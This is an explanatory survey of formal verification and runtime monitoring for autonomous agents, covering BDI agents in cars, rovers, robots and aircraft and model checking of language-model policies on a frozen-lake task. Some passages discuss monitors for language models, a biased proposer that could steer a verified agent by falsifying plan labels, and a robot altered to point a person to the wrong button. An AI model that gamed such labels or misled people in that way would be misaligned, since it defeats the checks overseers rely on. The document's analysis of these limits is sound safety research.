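*A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017) describes a Gwendolen agent that drives a simulated taxi on a square grid. The agent collects passengers, remembers the obstacles it has found, and refuses a ride if it believes something blocks the pick-up or drop-off point. If it can't avoid a collision, it should hit the obstacle that will damage the car least.

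The group checked this last rule with AJPF. If a collision is unavoidable, the agent chooses an obstacle that would cause low damage, or one that would cause moderate damage if there is no low-damage option. The published check covers one layout, with the taxi at (2,1) and obstacles at (1,1), (2,0) and (2,2), and a single ride. AJPF tried every assignment of damage levels to the obstacles and explored 25,465 states, with runs up to 444 steps long.

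The group say they wanted to verify the agent's plans, not to evaluate a real application. The rule illustrates the difference, because it ranks obstacles by damage to the car and the proof would be just as valid if the low-damage obstacle were a pedestrian.

Members of the same team took the requirements for their next study from the UK Highway Code. In *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021) formalised three of its rules on road junctions. They modelled the system as timed automata and checked the design with Uppaal. They then implemented an agent and its environment in MCAPL, the framework that contains AJPF, and used AJPF to check the agent's behaviour against the rules.

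In the platoon, each tool proved properties that the other could not. At the junction, the tools checked the same rules at two stages of development, so developers can find a flaw in the design before they write the agent. The second check adds less assurance about the rules themselves, because the design and the program could both pass if the researchers had misread the Highway Code.

### Four methods for one rover

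Radio messages take between 4 and 24 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a rover that made its own decisions could work much faster than one that waits for instructions. In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) added a Gwendolen agent to a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover. The agent patrols three waypoints. It should skip a waypoint while the radiation there is high, and keep the mast and arm closed in strong wind.

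No single tool suited the whole system. AJPF can check only agent programs, and most of the remaining software was in C++ or Python, for which the group considered proofs about the code itself infeasible. They therefore used a different method for each part:

| Part of the system | Method | Example of a property |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | AJPF | Whenever the rover executes a move to A, it eventually believes it is at A |
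| The agent's response to sensor readings | Dafny, a verifier that proves properties of programs with an automatic theorem prover | The rover selects no action until its wheels, arm and mast are ready |
| Messages to and from the wheels, arm and mast | FDR4, a model checker for CSP, a language that describes exchanges of messages | Whenever the software sends a task to the arm, it eventually receives a result |
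| The running simulation | ROSMonitoring, which intercepts messages and compares them with a specification | Wind and radiation readings are positive, and conditions count as "fine" if both are below 5 |

Each result depends on something outside its own row. The AJPF property can hold only if the environment model guarantees that the rover arrives, because with arbitrary percepts the checker would include runs in which arrival is never reported. FDR4 supports part of that assumption by showing that a device returns a result for every task. But that result may be a failure, and FDR4 checked a CSP model that the group built from the code, rather than the code itself.

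Dafny proved that the rover is never at waypoint B when the radiation there is too high. The proof applies to a Dafny version of the agent's decisions, not to the Gwendolen program. In that version, radiation at B decays over time, so the proof may not cover a sudden rise while the rover is already there.

Cardoso and colleagues leave the linking of these results to future work, so the rover has no equivalent of the platoon theorem. In *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics*, Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues (2019) had already outlined a possible link. For each component, the verifier specifies in first-order logic what the component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. Different tools can then check different components, as long as one component's guarantees imply the assumptions of the next. The last assumptions in such a chain concern the physical world,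 and no component can guarantee them.

### One specification for the proof and the monitor

Such assumptions matter most when a check with arbitrary percepts is too large and the verifier has to exclude some combinations. The proof then holds only if those combinations never occur. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that nobody can confirm assumptions about the environment before knowing where the software will run. They propose monitoring the assumptions after deployment.

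Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues built this into MCAPL in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (2021). The verifier writes the assumptions once, in a small language with three kinds of constraint. A "when" constraint allows one belief only while another holds, a "before" constraint fixes the order in which two things first occur, and a "cause" constraint states that an action produces a certain belief. A compiler turns the constraints into a trace expression, which defines the sequences of events that may occur. The tool then uses the trace expression to generate both the environment model for AJPF and a monitor for the running system.

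The group tested the method on the cruise control agent from the 2014 study, with two assumptions about its four percepts:

```
when car believes driver_accelerates it believes safe
car believes driver_accelerates before believing at_speed_limit
```

The property was that once the car has believed it is safe, it will always eventually believe again that it is safe or that it is braking. With arbitrary percepts, AJPF explored 7,378 states in about 12 minutes. With the two assumptions, it explored 2,947 states in four and a half minutes.

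Ferrando and colleagues then changed the program so that the agent no longer overrides a driver who accelerates in an unsafe situation. The changed program violates the property if percepts are arbitrary, because a driver who keeps accelerating can prevent the car from ever braking. It satisfies the property under the first assumption, that drivers never accelerate when it is unsafe. When the group violated this assumption in a motorway simulation, they could make the car crash. The monitor reported a violation at the moment of the unsafe acceleration.

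For the first assumption, the monitor only has to keep track of two beliefs. The following trace ends in the same violation:

| Event | Monitor's state afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | Not safe, driver not accelerating |
| `safe` appears | Safe, driver not accelerating |
| `driver_accelerates` appears | Safe, driver accelerating |
| `driver_accelerates` disappears | Safe, driver not accelerating |
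| `safe` disappears | Not safe, driver not accelerating |
| `driver_accelerates` appears | No permitted state: alarm |

The third state has no transition for `safe` disappearing. If the car in front brakes while the driver is still pressing the accelerator, the monitor raises an alarm even though the driver has done nothing new. So the assumption restricts the traffic as well as the driver, which is easy to overlook in the one-line version.

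The second assumption looks wrong. Ferrando and colleagues justify it by saying that a car must have accelerated to reach the speed limit. But `driver_accelerates` refers to the driver, and cruise control is meant to accelerate without the driver's help. On an ordinary journey, the agent would reach the limit by itself and set off the alarm. The environment model excludes the same journey, so the faster proof does not cover the agent's normal use. The language would have let the verifier require the agent's own action `accelerate` first, which is closer to the stated reason. The mistake is a good argument for monitoring, since the first test drive would expose it.

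When AJPF checked a version of the Curiosity rover that patrols four waypoints, it ran out of memory if percepts were arbitrary. Adding nine assumptions as constraints let it finish in 51 seconds, after exploring 10,438 states. One assumption was that the command to open the mast causes the belief that the mast is open. When the group made the mast fail in the simulation, the monitor raised an alarm at the agent's next command to the wheels. The monitor has no clock, so it can't detect a missing report until another event arrives. If the next command were dangerous with the mast closed, the alarm might come too late to stop it.

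The monitor took only about 0.5 milliseconds per event on average for the car and 0.7 for the rover, and this time did not increase over traces of 500 events.

### What an alarm means

An alarm means that the system is in a situation that the proof does not cover. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, distinguish alarms during testing from alarms in operation. During testing, the developers can correct the assumption, generate a new environment model and run AJPF again, repeating these steps until the assumptions match what they observe. In operation, the system can hand control to a person, switch to a failsafe mechanism, or reason again about whether its current situation is safe.

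The experiments end with an error message and do not implement a fallback. A fallback is harder to build for a car than for a rover, because a rover can usually stop and wait for instructions, while a car accelerating towards another vehicle may leave a human driver too little time to respond. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) uses a monitor that returns the set of failed assumptions, which gives a recovery procedure more information than an alarm alone.

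An alarm may be harmless. For example, a driver who presses both pedals may violate an assumption without any risk of a crash. Ferrando and colleagues leave it to others to separate critical violations from harmless ones, but too many harmless alarms would make an automatic fallback unusable.

The absence of an alarm is also only limited evidence that the assumptions hold. The monitor receives the same percepts as the agent, so a faulty radar misleads both. It can't refute a liveness assumption, such as that a message will eventually arrive, because it observes only a finite run. The group have also not proved that the generated environment model and the monitor permit the same behaviour. The model delivers a set of percepts at once, whereas the monitor receives them one at a time, so the order of two simultaneous reports could determine whether the monitor raises an alarm.

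Despite these limits, monitoring an assumption is better than leaving it unchecked. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* that developers often treat assurance before and after deployment as separate tasks, which leaves them with a safety argument that can't adapt when the system or its surroundings change.

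### Monitors and language models

The cruise control study verified the agent and monitored its environment. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, proposes monitoring the decision-maker as well when it is a language model. A language model's internal reasoning is too opaque to verify in advance, but a monitor can compare its outputs with a specification. The simplest monitors would filter out forbidden words or patterns. Others would enforce rules about the order of events, or estimate whether a violation is about to occur. Ferrando cites RvLLM as an existing example. It checks a model's responses against constraints from the relevant field and, if a response violates them, makes the model try again or give no answer.

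For a BDI agent, the monitor indicates whether an existing proof still applies. A language model has no such proof, so the only guarantee is whatever the monitor can enforce. A monitor placed between the model and the actuators can block a forbidden command, but it can't ensure that the model ever produces a useful one.

Ferrando also wants language models to help the monitors by translating English requirements into formal specifications or predicting how a run will continue. For example, a model trained on driving logs might predict that a car will brake after a pedestrian appears near a crossing, and the monitor could use the prediction to estimate the risk of a violation earlier. If predictions prove unreliable, the monitor would discard them and check only what it has observed, so Ferrando argues that correctness is never at risk.

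That seems right for predictions, as long as they can add warnings but not suppress them. It does not hold for translation, because a monitor with a mistranslated rule will enforce the wrong rule. Ferrando accepts that people or tools must validate any specification a language model writes. Speed is another obstacle, since a query to a language model may take far longer than the half millisecond the cruise control monitor needed. The paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiments.

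A more conservative option is to keep the language model, or any other learned component, out of the main decisions. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, recommend using a BDI agent for choices such as the next waypoint and limiting machine learning to narrower tasks such as classifying images. They argue that people can inspect a BDI agent's logic relatively easily and that tools such as AJPF can verify its decisions. The paper dates from October 2022, before language model agents came into wide use, so it does not assess them.

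Luckcuck and colleagues give the example of a rover that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store and must stay a minimum distance from the storage drums. All information passes through the BDI agent and a component that explains its decisions. An inspector could ask why the rover can't go to a certain waypoint. The agent would then test the instruction without carrying it out, and the component would report which condition failed, such as the minimum distance from a drum. This requires a change to the agent's reasoning cycle, which they had not yet implemented.

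## Robots and aircraft that choose among options proposed by another program

A BDI agent can choose only among the plans in its library, which may contain nothing suitable when something unexpected happens. A route planner, a simulator or a learned component can propose new options, but such programs are hard to verify. Several studies therefore verified only a small program that chooses among the proposals. The choices are ethical, such as whether a robot should bump into a person who is about to fall into a hole.

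### A robot that simulates its options

Alan Winfield and colleagues in Bristol built a "consequence engine" for small, simple robots called e-pucks. Before the robot acts, the engine simulates every available action and predicts the outcome for the robot and any people nearby. In the published design, a safe outcome scores 0, a collision 4 and a fall into a hole 10. If people are equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine permits every action that is safe for the robot. Otherwise it permits only the actions with the lowest score for people, even if the robot has to break its usual rule against collisions.

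In the experiments, other e-pucks stood in for the people. With one, the robot always diverted it from the hole. With two, the robot saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Trials like these can't establish that the engine always picks the best action available. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield set out to prove that in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015).

They wanted to use AJPF, but the engine was a Python program with no beliefs, goals or plans. They rewrote it with the AIL toolkit as a small language with two rules, and had a working prototype in less than a week. One rule runs the simulation and attaches the predicted outcomes to each action. The other filters the actions. If A is the set of available actions, and H(a) and R(a) are the total scores of action a for the humans and for the robot, the filter works like this:

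```
A1 = the actions in A  with the lowest H(a)
A2 = the actions in A1 with the lowest R(a)
```

A simple agent then takes whichever action in A2 brings it closest to its goal. In this version, no benefit to the robot can outweigh harm to a human. The original robots used a weighted sum of dangers and distances, which guarantees this only if the weights are suitable. The proofs therefore apply to the rewritten engine, not directly to the program that ran on the robots.

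### Two humans on a grid

For the first checks, the group put the robot and two humans on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fall, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and a human in danger.

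The group then tried a weaker property, that a human in danger does not fall if the robot has a safe path to them. The published formula for human 1 is

□(`B(r,danger(h1))` ∧ `B(r,path_to(h1))`) → □¬`B(r,h1(hole))`

With the brackets placed this way, the condition on the left has to hold throughout the run. It probably never does, because the robot can't tell that a human is in danger until that human has moved. The formula would then be true however the robot behaved. The brackets may be a misprint.

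An export to the probabilistic checker PRISM showed that human 1 never falls and human 2 falls with probability 0.71875 (23/32). The robot always begins by moving to the far corner, the closest it can safely get to its goal in one move. When human 2 then approaches the hole, the hole is in the robot's way. The engine allows the first move because it simulates only one action at a time and can't detect when a harmless move will leave the robot with no good options later.

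The physical robots saved at least one person in only 58% of runs, whereas the simulated robot always saves human 1, so these probabilities do not predict how the physical robots will perform. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid, on which the robot can reach any square in a single step.

### Every combination of predicted outcomes

The group also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions and let AJPF assign each one any combination of four outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human collides with something, and the robot collides with something. That makes 16 possible sets of outcomes per action and 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations across all four actions. The engine stored the predicted outcomes and its selection as beliefs so the properties AJPF checked could refer to them.

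AJPF proved that if the simulator predicts the human will fall after the action the engine selects, it predicts the same for the other three actions. AJPF also proved that if the selected action is predicted to make the robot fall, each alternative is predicted to make the robot fall or harm the human. These results don't depend on how the simulator works or how accurate it is.

They do depend on the number and kind of outcomes. With the scores from the original design, three collisions (12) would count as worse than one fall (10), so the engine might let one person fall to avoid colliding with three. The check could not reveal this problem because each outcome occurred at most once per action.

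### Plans labelled with the principles they breach

An aircraft in an emergency needs a whole plan rather than a single move of the kind a robot can simulate. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that chooses among such plans according to an ethical policy. The same group's earlier conference paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), sets out the design for an unmanned aircraft.

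The agent runs in Ethan, an extension of Gwendolen. The group assume that the plans in the agent's library are ethical, since the programmer can verify them in advance against the Rules of the Air. Ethan requests new plans from an external planner only if no library plan applies or the applicable ones have already failed. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical principles it could breach. The group wrote the plans and labels for each scenario by hand instead of building a general planner.

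The policy gives each principle a rank, and a higher rank means a more serious breach. To compare two plans, the agent finds the highest rank at which they differ in number of breaches and prefers the plan with fewer breaches at that rank. No number of minor breaches can therefore outweigh a serious one. The ranks may differ between phases of flight. The planner receives the list of principles but not their ranks, so the aircraft's policy can remain private.

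### An emergency landing

In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe place to land. The planner returns three options:

| Landing site | Principles at risk, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Do not damage critical infrastructure (4); do not hit objects on the ground (3); obey the 500-feet rule (2); do not damage the aircraft (1) |
| Field with people in it | Do not collide with people (5); obey the 500-feet rule (2) |
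| Empty public road | Do not damage critical infrastructure (4); obey the 500-feet rule (2) |

Only the field with people has a breach at rank 5, so the agent rejects it. The other two sites each have one breach at rank 4. At rank 3, the field with power lines has one breach and the road has none, so the agent lands on the road.

The group ran AJPF on a different scenario, where another aircraft approaches head-on and the usual right turn has failed. The planner offers a left turn, which breaks the rule about turning right (rank 2), and a return to base, which risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4). It also offers an emergency landing, which carries the same collision risk and may break the 500-feet rule (rank 2) and hit objects on the ground (rank 3). AJPF let the other aircraft appear or disappear at any point, so it covered every order in which the plans could succeed or fail. It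 proved four formulas, one per principle, and each proof took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states. Together they show that if the chosen plan breaches a principle, every untried plan breaches one that is at least as serious.

Satisfying these four formulas is a little weaker than choosing the least bad plan. Suppose the left turn has failed and both remaining plans risk hitting an aircraft. The policy prefers the return to base because it breaches nothing else, but an agent that chose the emergency landing would still satisfy all four formulas. Dennis and colleagues write that further properties of the same kind can establish the full claim.

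### What holds for any proposer

The aircraft check varied whether the plans worked but kept the plans and their labels fixed. The check of the consequence engine allowed any labels, so it establishes more about other programs that might propose the options. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues applied this more general method to a program that ran on a physical robot (*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, 2019).

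One robot chooses between tasks according to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics: protect humans, then obey orders, then protect itself. A simulator predicts how each task would turn out, and a BDI-style module compares the results. During verification, AJPF replaced the simulator and, for each pair of tasks and each law, tried the cases where the first task is better, the second is better, and neither is better. It proved, for example, that if the module picks the task that is more dangerous to the robot, the other task is worse under one of the first two laws.

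The group also wanted to prove that the module always picks a task. This was false when comparisons could be arbitrary, because task 1 could be better than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1. There is then no best task, so the module picks none. The proof succeeded once the group assumed that comparisons are never circular, which they argue follows from basic facts about distances.

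| Tasks to compare | States | Time per property about the laws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| 3, without circular comparisons | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

Without the extra assumption, the check with three tasks was still running after a week, and the group stopped it. Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks sufficient because the robot's planner adds three when a human is in danger. But in their rescue experiments, the module compared those three with the two original destinations, so the proof doesn't quite cover the robot's choice among five options.

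Within such limits, verification guarantees that the agent chooses an option no worse than the others on offer, judged by their labels and the policy. This holds whether the options come from a route planner, a simulator or a language model. However, verification does not ensure that any of the options is good. If the planner overlooks an empty field nearby, the agent lands on the road, and every formula about its choice remains true.

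### One missing label

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the labels are true. Suppose the people in the second field are standing under trees and the planner misses them. It leaves out one label, "do not collide with people":

| Landing site | Ranks with correct labels | Ranks with one label missing |
|---|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Field with people in it | 5, 2 | 2 |
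| Empty public road | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |
| **Agent's choice** | **Road** | **Field with people in it** |

The agent now lands among the people. Its choice is correct given its beliefs, since both alternatives have a breach at rank 4 and this field appears to have nothing worse than rank 2. The summary of the 2016 article includes the necessary qualification that the agent chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs".

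The cruise control agent depended on its radar in the same way, but a label is harder to check than a radar reading because it predicts the result of an action the aircraft has not yet taken. A biased proposer could also get any plan it offers selected by leaving out that plan's labels and adding serious ones to the others, and the verified agent could not detect this.

### Errors in the policy

*Formal Raising*, a 2026 paper on building ethical rules into AI development, describes the aircraft work as showing that an agent selects the most ethical plan ["according to a specified policy"]. The policy can be wrong even if every label is right. The 2013 paper has an example, in a scenario where an aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. The text ranks a collision with a manned aircraft as the worst outcome (4) and damage to the agent's own aircraft as the least serious (1), but the printed program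 swaps these ranks. Under the paper's definition, an agent that correctly followed the printed ranks would continue straight towards the manned aircraft.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, deliberately changed how a robot scored its options. The original robot helped a person, played by a second robot, choose the correct one of two buttons. It predicted the results of five possible actions and took the one with the best outcome for the person. Changing a single line of code made it maximise its own reward instead, and it went to the correct button itself without regard to the person. When they reversed the sign of the person's score, it pointed the person to the wrong button. All three versions used the same simulator and selection procedure, so a proof that the robot picks the highest-scoring action would apply to the harmful robot as well as the helpful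 one.

### Whether verification has missed the hard part

These studies can be criticised for verifying the easy part, which is comparing a few ranks. It is harder to decide that a landing endangers people and that this matters more than a damaged road. The labels and the policy contain these judgements, and the proofs take both as given.

In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) concede that the case studies in the field either produce their labels by very simple means or rely on an "oracle" to supply them. They propose a separate component for each kind of ethical consideration, such as safety or privacy, which would assess the options and pass its findings to a verified "arbiter". Developers could then test the accuracy of each component separately from the arbiter's reasoning. This division is sensible, but they acknowledge that the architecture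 doesn't itself solve any of the problems.

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) addresses the policy more directly. Dennis and Fisher argue that a system isn't correct by construction just because the people affected by it have approved its values and priorities. They give the example of a smart home that failed to evacuate its occupants during a fire at night. The home followed the principle of double effect, which requires, among other things, that a bad effect not be the means to a good one. Its designers gave people's safety a value of +10 and switched-on lights a value of −1, because lights use electricity. Each value looks reasonable. But people can't leave until they can see, so evacuating them required turning on the lights. That made a bad effect the means to a good one, so the home ruled out the evacuation.

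Dennis and Fisher conclude that developers should check that the program applies its ethical rules correctly, as in the proofs about the robots. They should also check that the rules give the right answer in specific scenarios, for example that the home always evacuates if there is a fire. For the aircraft, they added an empty field to the three landing sites and checked every combination of available sites. The aircraft landed on the road only if the empty field was not available.

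Scenario checks are a good way to test the policy. One would have revealed both the smart home's mistake and the reversed ranks, as long as someone had thought of the scenario. They are less useful for testing the labels, because the researchers write those when they set up the scenario. In the 2024 version of the landing, the road and the field with power lines each have only one label, damage to property, so the policy ranks them as equally bad. Under the more detailed 2013 labels, the road was clearly better. Model checking can establish what the agent does under either set of labels, but not which set describes the landing sites better.

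## A language model on a frozen lake: querying the model during model checking

The verified decision-makers on the robots and the aircraft were ordinary programs that a checker could execute. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) checks agents whose every choice comes from a language model. Its tool queries the language model while building the state graph, much as AJPF runs the agent's own program, so nobody has to describe how the language model chooses. But the verifier has to supply a complete model of the world with all its probabilities, which most of the BDI studies avoided.

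### Markov decision processes and policies

That model of the world is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent chooses an action and chance then determines the result. An MDP has a finite set of states, a starting state and a set of actions. For each state s and each action a available there, it gives the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to each next state s′. Earlier states and actions don't affect these probabilities.

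In the main example, an agent crosses a frozen lake from cell 0 to a frisbee in cell 15. The cells in brackets are holes:

```
  0     1     2     3
  4    [5]    6    [7]
  8     9    10   [11]
[12]   13    14    15
```

The actions are UP, DOWN, LEFT and RIGHT. The agent moves in the chosen direction or slips to either side, each with a probability of about 0.33, but never slips backwards. If the edge of the grid blocks a move, the agent stays where it is. From cell 9, for example, DOWN can lead to cell 13, 8 or 10, but not to the hole in cell 5.

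A policy π assigns an action to each state. Gross and his colleagues build theirs from three parts:

π(s) = O(f(I(s)))

The encoder I turns the state into a prompt, the language model f returns a reply, and the parser O extracts an action from the reply. If the parser finds no valid action, it uses a default or reports an error. Once the policy π is fixed, the agent has no choices left, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain with transition probabilities P(s, π(s), s′).

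The tool checks properties in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which attaches probabilities to temporal formulas. For example, P≤0.1(F `water`) means that the probability of the agent eventually falling into the water is at most 0.1. Storm, the model checker behind the tool, can also compute the probability itself. Let x(s) be the probability of eventually falling in from cell s. It is 1 in a hole and 0 at the frisbee, and in any other cell it is the average of x over the possible next cells, weighted by their probabilities. Storm solves these equations for all cells together. If they have several solutions, the smallest is the right one. The result is computed from all possible runs rather than estimated from a sample.

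### One prompt per cell

The prompt describes the grid, the holes, the slippery ice and the aim of reaching cell 15. It then gives the current position and asks for the name of an action and nothing else. The check starts in cell 0 and repeats four steps:

1. Put the number of the cell into the prompt and query the model.
2. Parse the reply into an action.
3. Add the cells to which this action can lead, with their probabilities.
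4. Continue with any cell that is new, until there are none left.

The tool explores only the results of actions the model chooses, so it needs at most one reply per state. It then passes the finished chain to Storm.

Gross and his colleagues tested five small open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on a local machine. For comparison, they trained a small neural network by trial and error. The table gives their results for the lake.

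| Decision-maker | Probability of falling in | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 | 17 | 15,276 seconds |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 17 | 13 seconds |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.96 | 17 | 3 seconds |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 | 17 | 14 seconds |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 4 | 0.5 seconds |
| Trained network | 0.18 | 14 | Under 1 second |

An agent that picked directions at random would have a 0.986 probability of falling in, so four of the five models did hardly better than chance. These models are small, so their results are weak evidence of what the strongest current models would do with the same prompt.

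An agent that is trying to reach the frisbee can't do better than the trained network's 0.18. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, computed the best possible chance of reaching it as 0.822.

Almost all the time went into waiting for replies. DeepSeek-R1 was the smallest of the five models, but it generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Checking the lake with it took more than four hours for at most 17 prompts, or about a quarter of an hour each. In a second task, a simplified stock market, the group stopped the DeepSeek-R1 check after five hours, before it had finished.

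A third task shows why the parser should count as part of the policy. A taxi must reach a petrol station before its tank is empty, and under DeepSeek-R1 it never ran out of fuel. But two of the model's replies were invalid, and the run had only six states. The result therefore applies to the model together with the parser's rule for handling invalid replies, and a different default action might have changed it.

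### Why one model never fell in

Mistral's probability of 0 is the best figure in the table, better even than the trained network's. The number of states and transitions reveals how it came about. The check found four states and ten transitions, which is what a model produces if it always answers UP:

| Cell | Where UP can lead | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
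| 3 | 2, 3 | 2 |

The edge of the grid blocks the upward move, and the agent can slip only to the left or right. It slides along the top row forever and never comes near a hole.

No other policy fits the result. Cells 1 and 3 are directly above holes, and any move except UP can send the agent into the hole below. If the agent left the top row from cell 0 or 2, it would visit more than four cells or risk falling into a hole.

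The agent also never reaches the frisbee, which was the only aim in its prompt, even though it satisfies the safety property. A second query for the probability of reaching cell 15 would have shown this. The stock market results have the same weakness. Three models had a zero probability of bankruptcy, but so would a trader who never bought anything, and the group did not report how often the models made money.

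### An arbitrary chooser and a guard

The checker can also treat the language model's reply as an arbitrary choice. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* that the standard queries on an MDP cover every policy. Storm then needs no prompts to return the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy can achieve.

An agent that always answers UP has probability 0 of falling into a hole, the lowest possible, and one that always answers LEFT has probability 1, the highest. The LEFT agent stays in the left column because the edge blocks its intended move and it can slip only up or down. From any cell in this column, three downward slips in a row, which have a probability of about 1 in 27, are enough to reach the hole in cell 12. The agent therefore falls in eventually, after 18 moves on average. Because the possible probabilities range from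 0 to 1, nothing is guaranteed about whether an unknown model will fall in.

Ordinary code has to remove some of the model's options to get a guarantee. In BDI terms, each move becomes a plan with a guard that depends on the cell. The obvious guard, which forbids any move that could immediately end in a hole, is not enough. Every move in cell 6 carries that risk, so there the guard allows only LEFT and RIGHT, which have one hole among their three possible results instead of two. In cell 14 the model may still choose LEFT, which never lands on the frisbee, and it can keep returning to cell 6 until it falls in, so the highest probability of falling into a hole is still 1.

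The strictest guard permits a move only if the agent can still guarantee afterwards that it will never fall into the water. In the top row, only UP meets this condition. Under this guard, no model ever falls in, but none reaches the frisbee.

A useful guard has to accept some risk:

```
cell 0:  LEFT, DOWN or RIGHT     cell 8:   UP
cell 1:  UP                      cell 9:   DOWN
cell 2:  UP                      cell 10:  LEFT
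cell 3:  UP                      cell 13:  RIGHT
cell 4:  LEFT                    cell 14:  DOWN
cell 6:  LEFT or RIGHT
```

If the model outputs a move that isn't permitted, the code substitutes the first permitted one. The agent can now fall in only from cell 6. If each of the three results of a move has a probability of exactly one third, the equations give a 14/17 (about 0.82) chance of reaching the frisbee and a 3/17 chance of falling in, whatever the model outputs.

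| Permitted moves | Falls in | Reaches the frisbee |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.82 |
| No immediate risk, where possible | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.82 |
| No risk at any later time | 0 | 0 |
| The guard above | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| The guard above, plus RIGHT in cell 14 | 0.18 to 0.26 | 0.74 to 0.82 |

The last row shows how a little freedom can raise the risk. RIGHT is the natural answer in cell 14 because it heads straight for the frisbee, but the agent may slip up to cell 10 and drift from there to cell 6. A model that always answered RIGHT in cell 14 would raise the risk from 0.18 to 0.26.

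The guard above matches the best possible policy, but only because it leaves the language model a choice in just two cells, and neither choice affects the result. Anyone with the full MDP could compute the best policy with Storm and wouldn't need the language model. On such tasks, querying the language model is mainly useful for comparing language models exactly, which is how Gross and his colleagues present it. A guard would be more valuable in a task where engineers can model the dangers but not everything that makes an action useful.

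### Fixed seeds and new versions

A language model normally draws each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Gross and his colleagues fixed the random seed to make each reply repeatable. Fixing the seed selects one of the many policies that sampling could produce, and the model checking result holds only for that policy.

Small deviations can matter a lot over a long run. Suppose that a model on the top row answers UP 99 times out of 100 and DOWN once. Each move then has a 1 in 300 chance of taking the agent down a row, where two of the four cells are holes. Over an unlimited run the agent almost certainly falls into a hole, although a check with a favourable seed would have given the probability of this as 0.

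If the probabilities of the replies were known, Storm could include them in the chain, but the software that ran the models didn't provide them. The same researchers had used such probabilities to check generated text in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025). At each step, their tool follows only the most likely tokens (words or parts of words) until these cover a set share of the probability, such as 90%, or until it reaches a maximum number of tokens. It puts the rest into a single end state. This matters much less for a one-word answer than for a longer text. If every step covers just 90%, ten steps cover only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the tool can't determine what happens in the other 65%.

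Even a fixed seed does not guarantee identical replies. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process requests from several users in batches, and that batch size can change the order of the arithmetic. This changes the rounding slightly, which occasionally makes a different word the most likely. It can happen even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely word. The checker queries the model once for each cell, but the agent may return to that cell many times and must get the same reply each time.

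The result also depends on the exact wording of the prompt. In their work on generated text, Gross and his colleagues found that replacing a word with a synonym could significantly change a model's behaviour. A proof about the lake covers at most 17 strings of text, and adding the time of day to the prompt would invalidate it.

A new version of the model also needs a new proof. On a task this small, that takes little effort, since the tool is automatic and most of the lake checks took under 15 seconds. Undetected updates are a bigger problem. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud providers may replace a model without changing its name. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can keep the version that was checked, but a customer of a cloud service may have a proof about a model that is no longer in use.

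### Conversation history

In the frozen lake example, each prompt contains only the agent's current position. An ordinary language model agent's prompt grows as it acts, so the checker has to treat two different histories as two different states, even if both end in the same cell.

Take the model that always answers UP, and suppose that its prompt lists all the cells it has visited. The number of prompts needed to check a run is the number of different paths along the top row:

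| Length of run | Prompts without history | Prompts with full history |
|---|---|---|
| 5 moves | 4 | 55 |
| 10 moves | 4 | 6,765 |
| 20 moves | 4 | 102,334,155 |

At Mistral's rate of about eight prompts a second, checking ten moves would take 14 minutes and twenty moves almost five months. Without history, the check ends when the agent returns to cells that the model checker has already explored. A growing history never repeats, so a check with no limit on moves would never finish. This agent has only four cells and two or three possible results per move, while an agent that calls a tool returning free text can get far more possible results.

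Shortening the history would leave fewer prompts to check. With only the current and previous cells in the prompt, there would be 11, one for each of the ten transitions and one for the start. But the deployed agent must then have the same limited memory as the agent in the proof.

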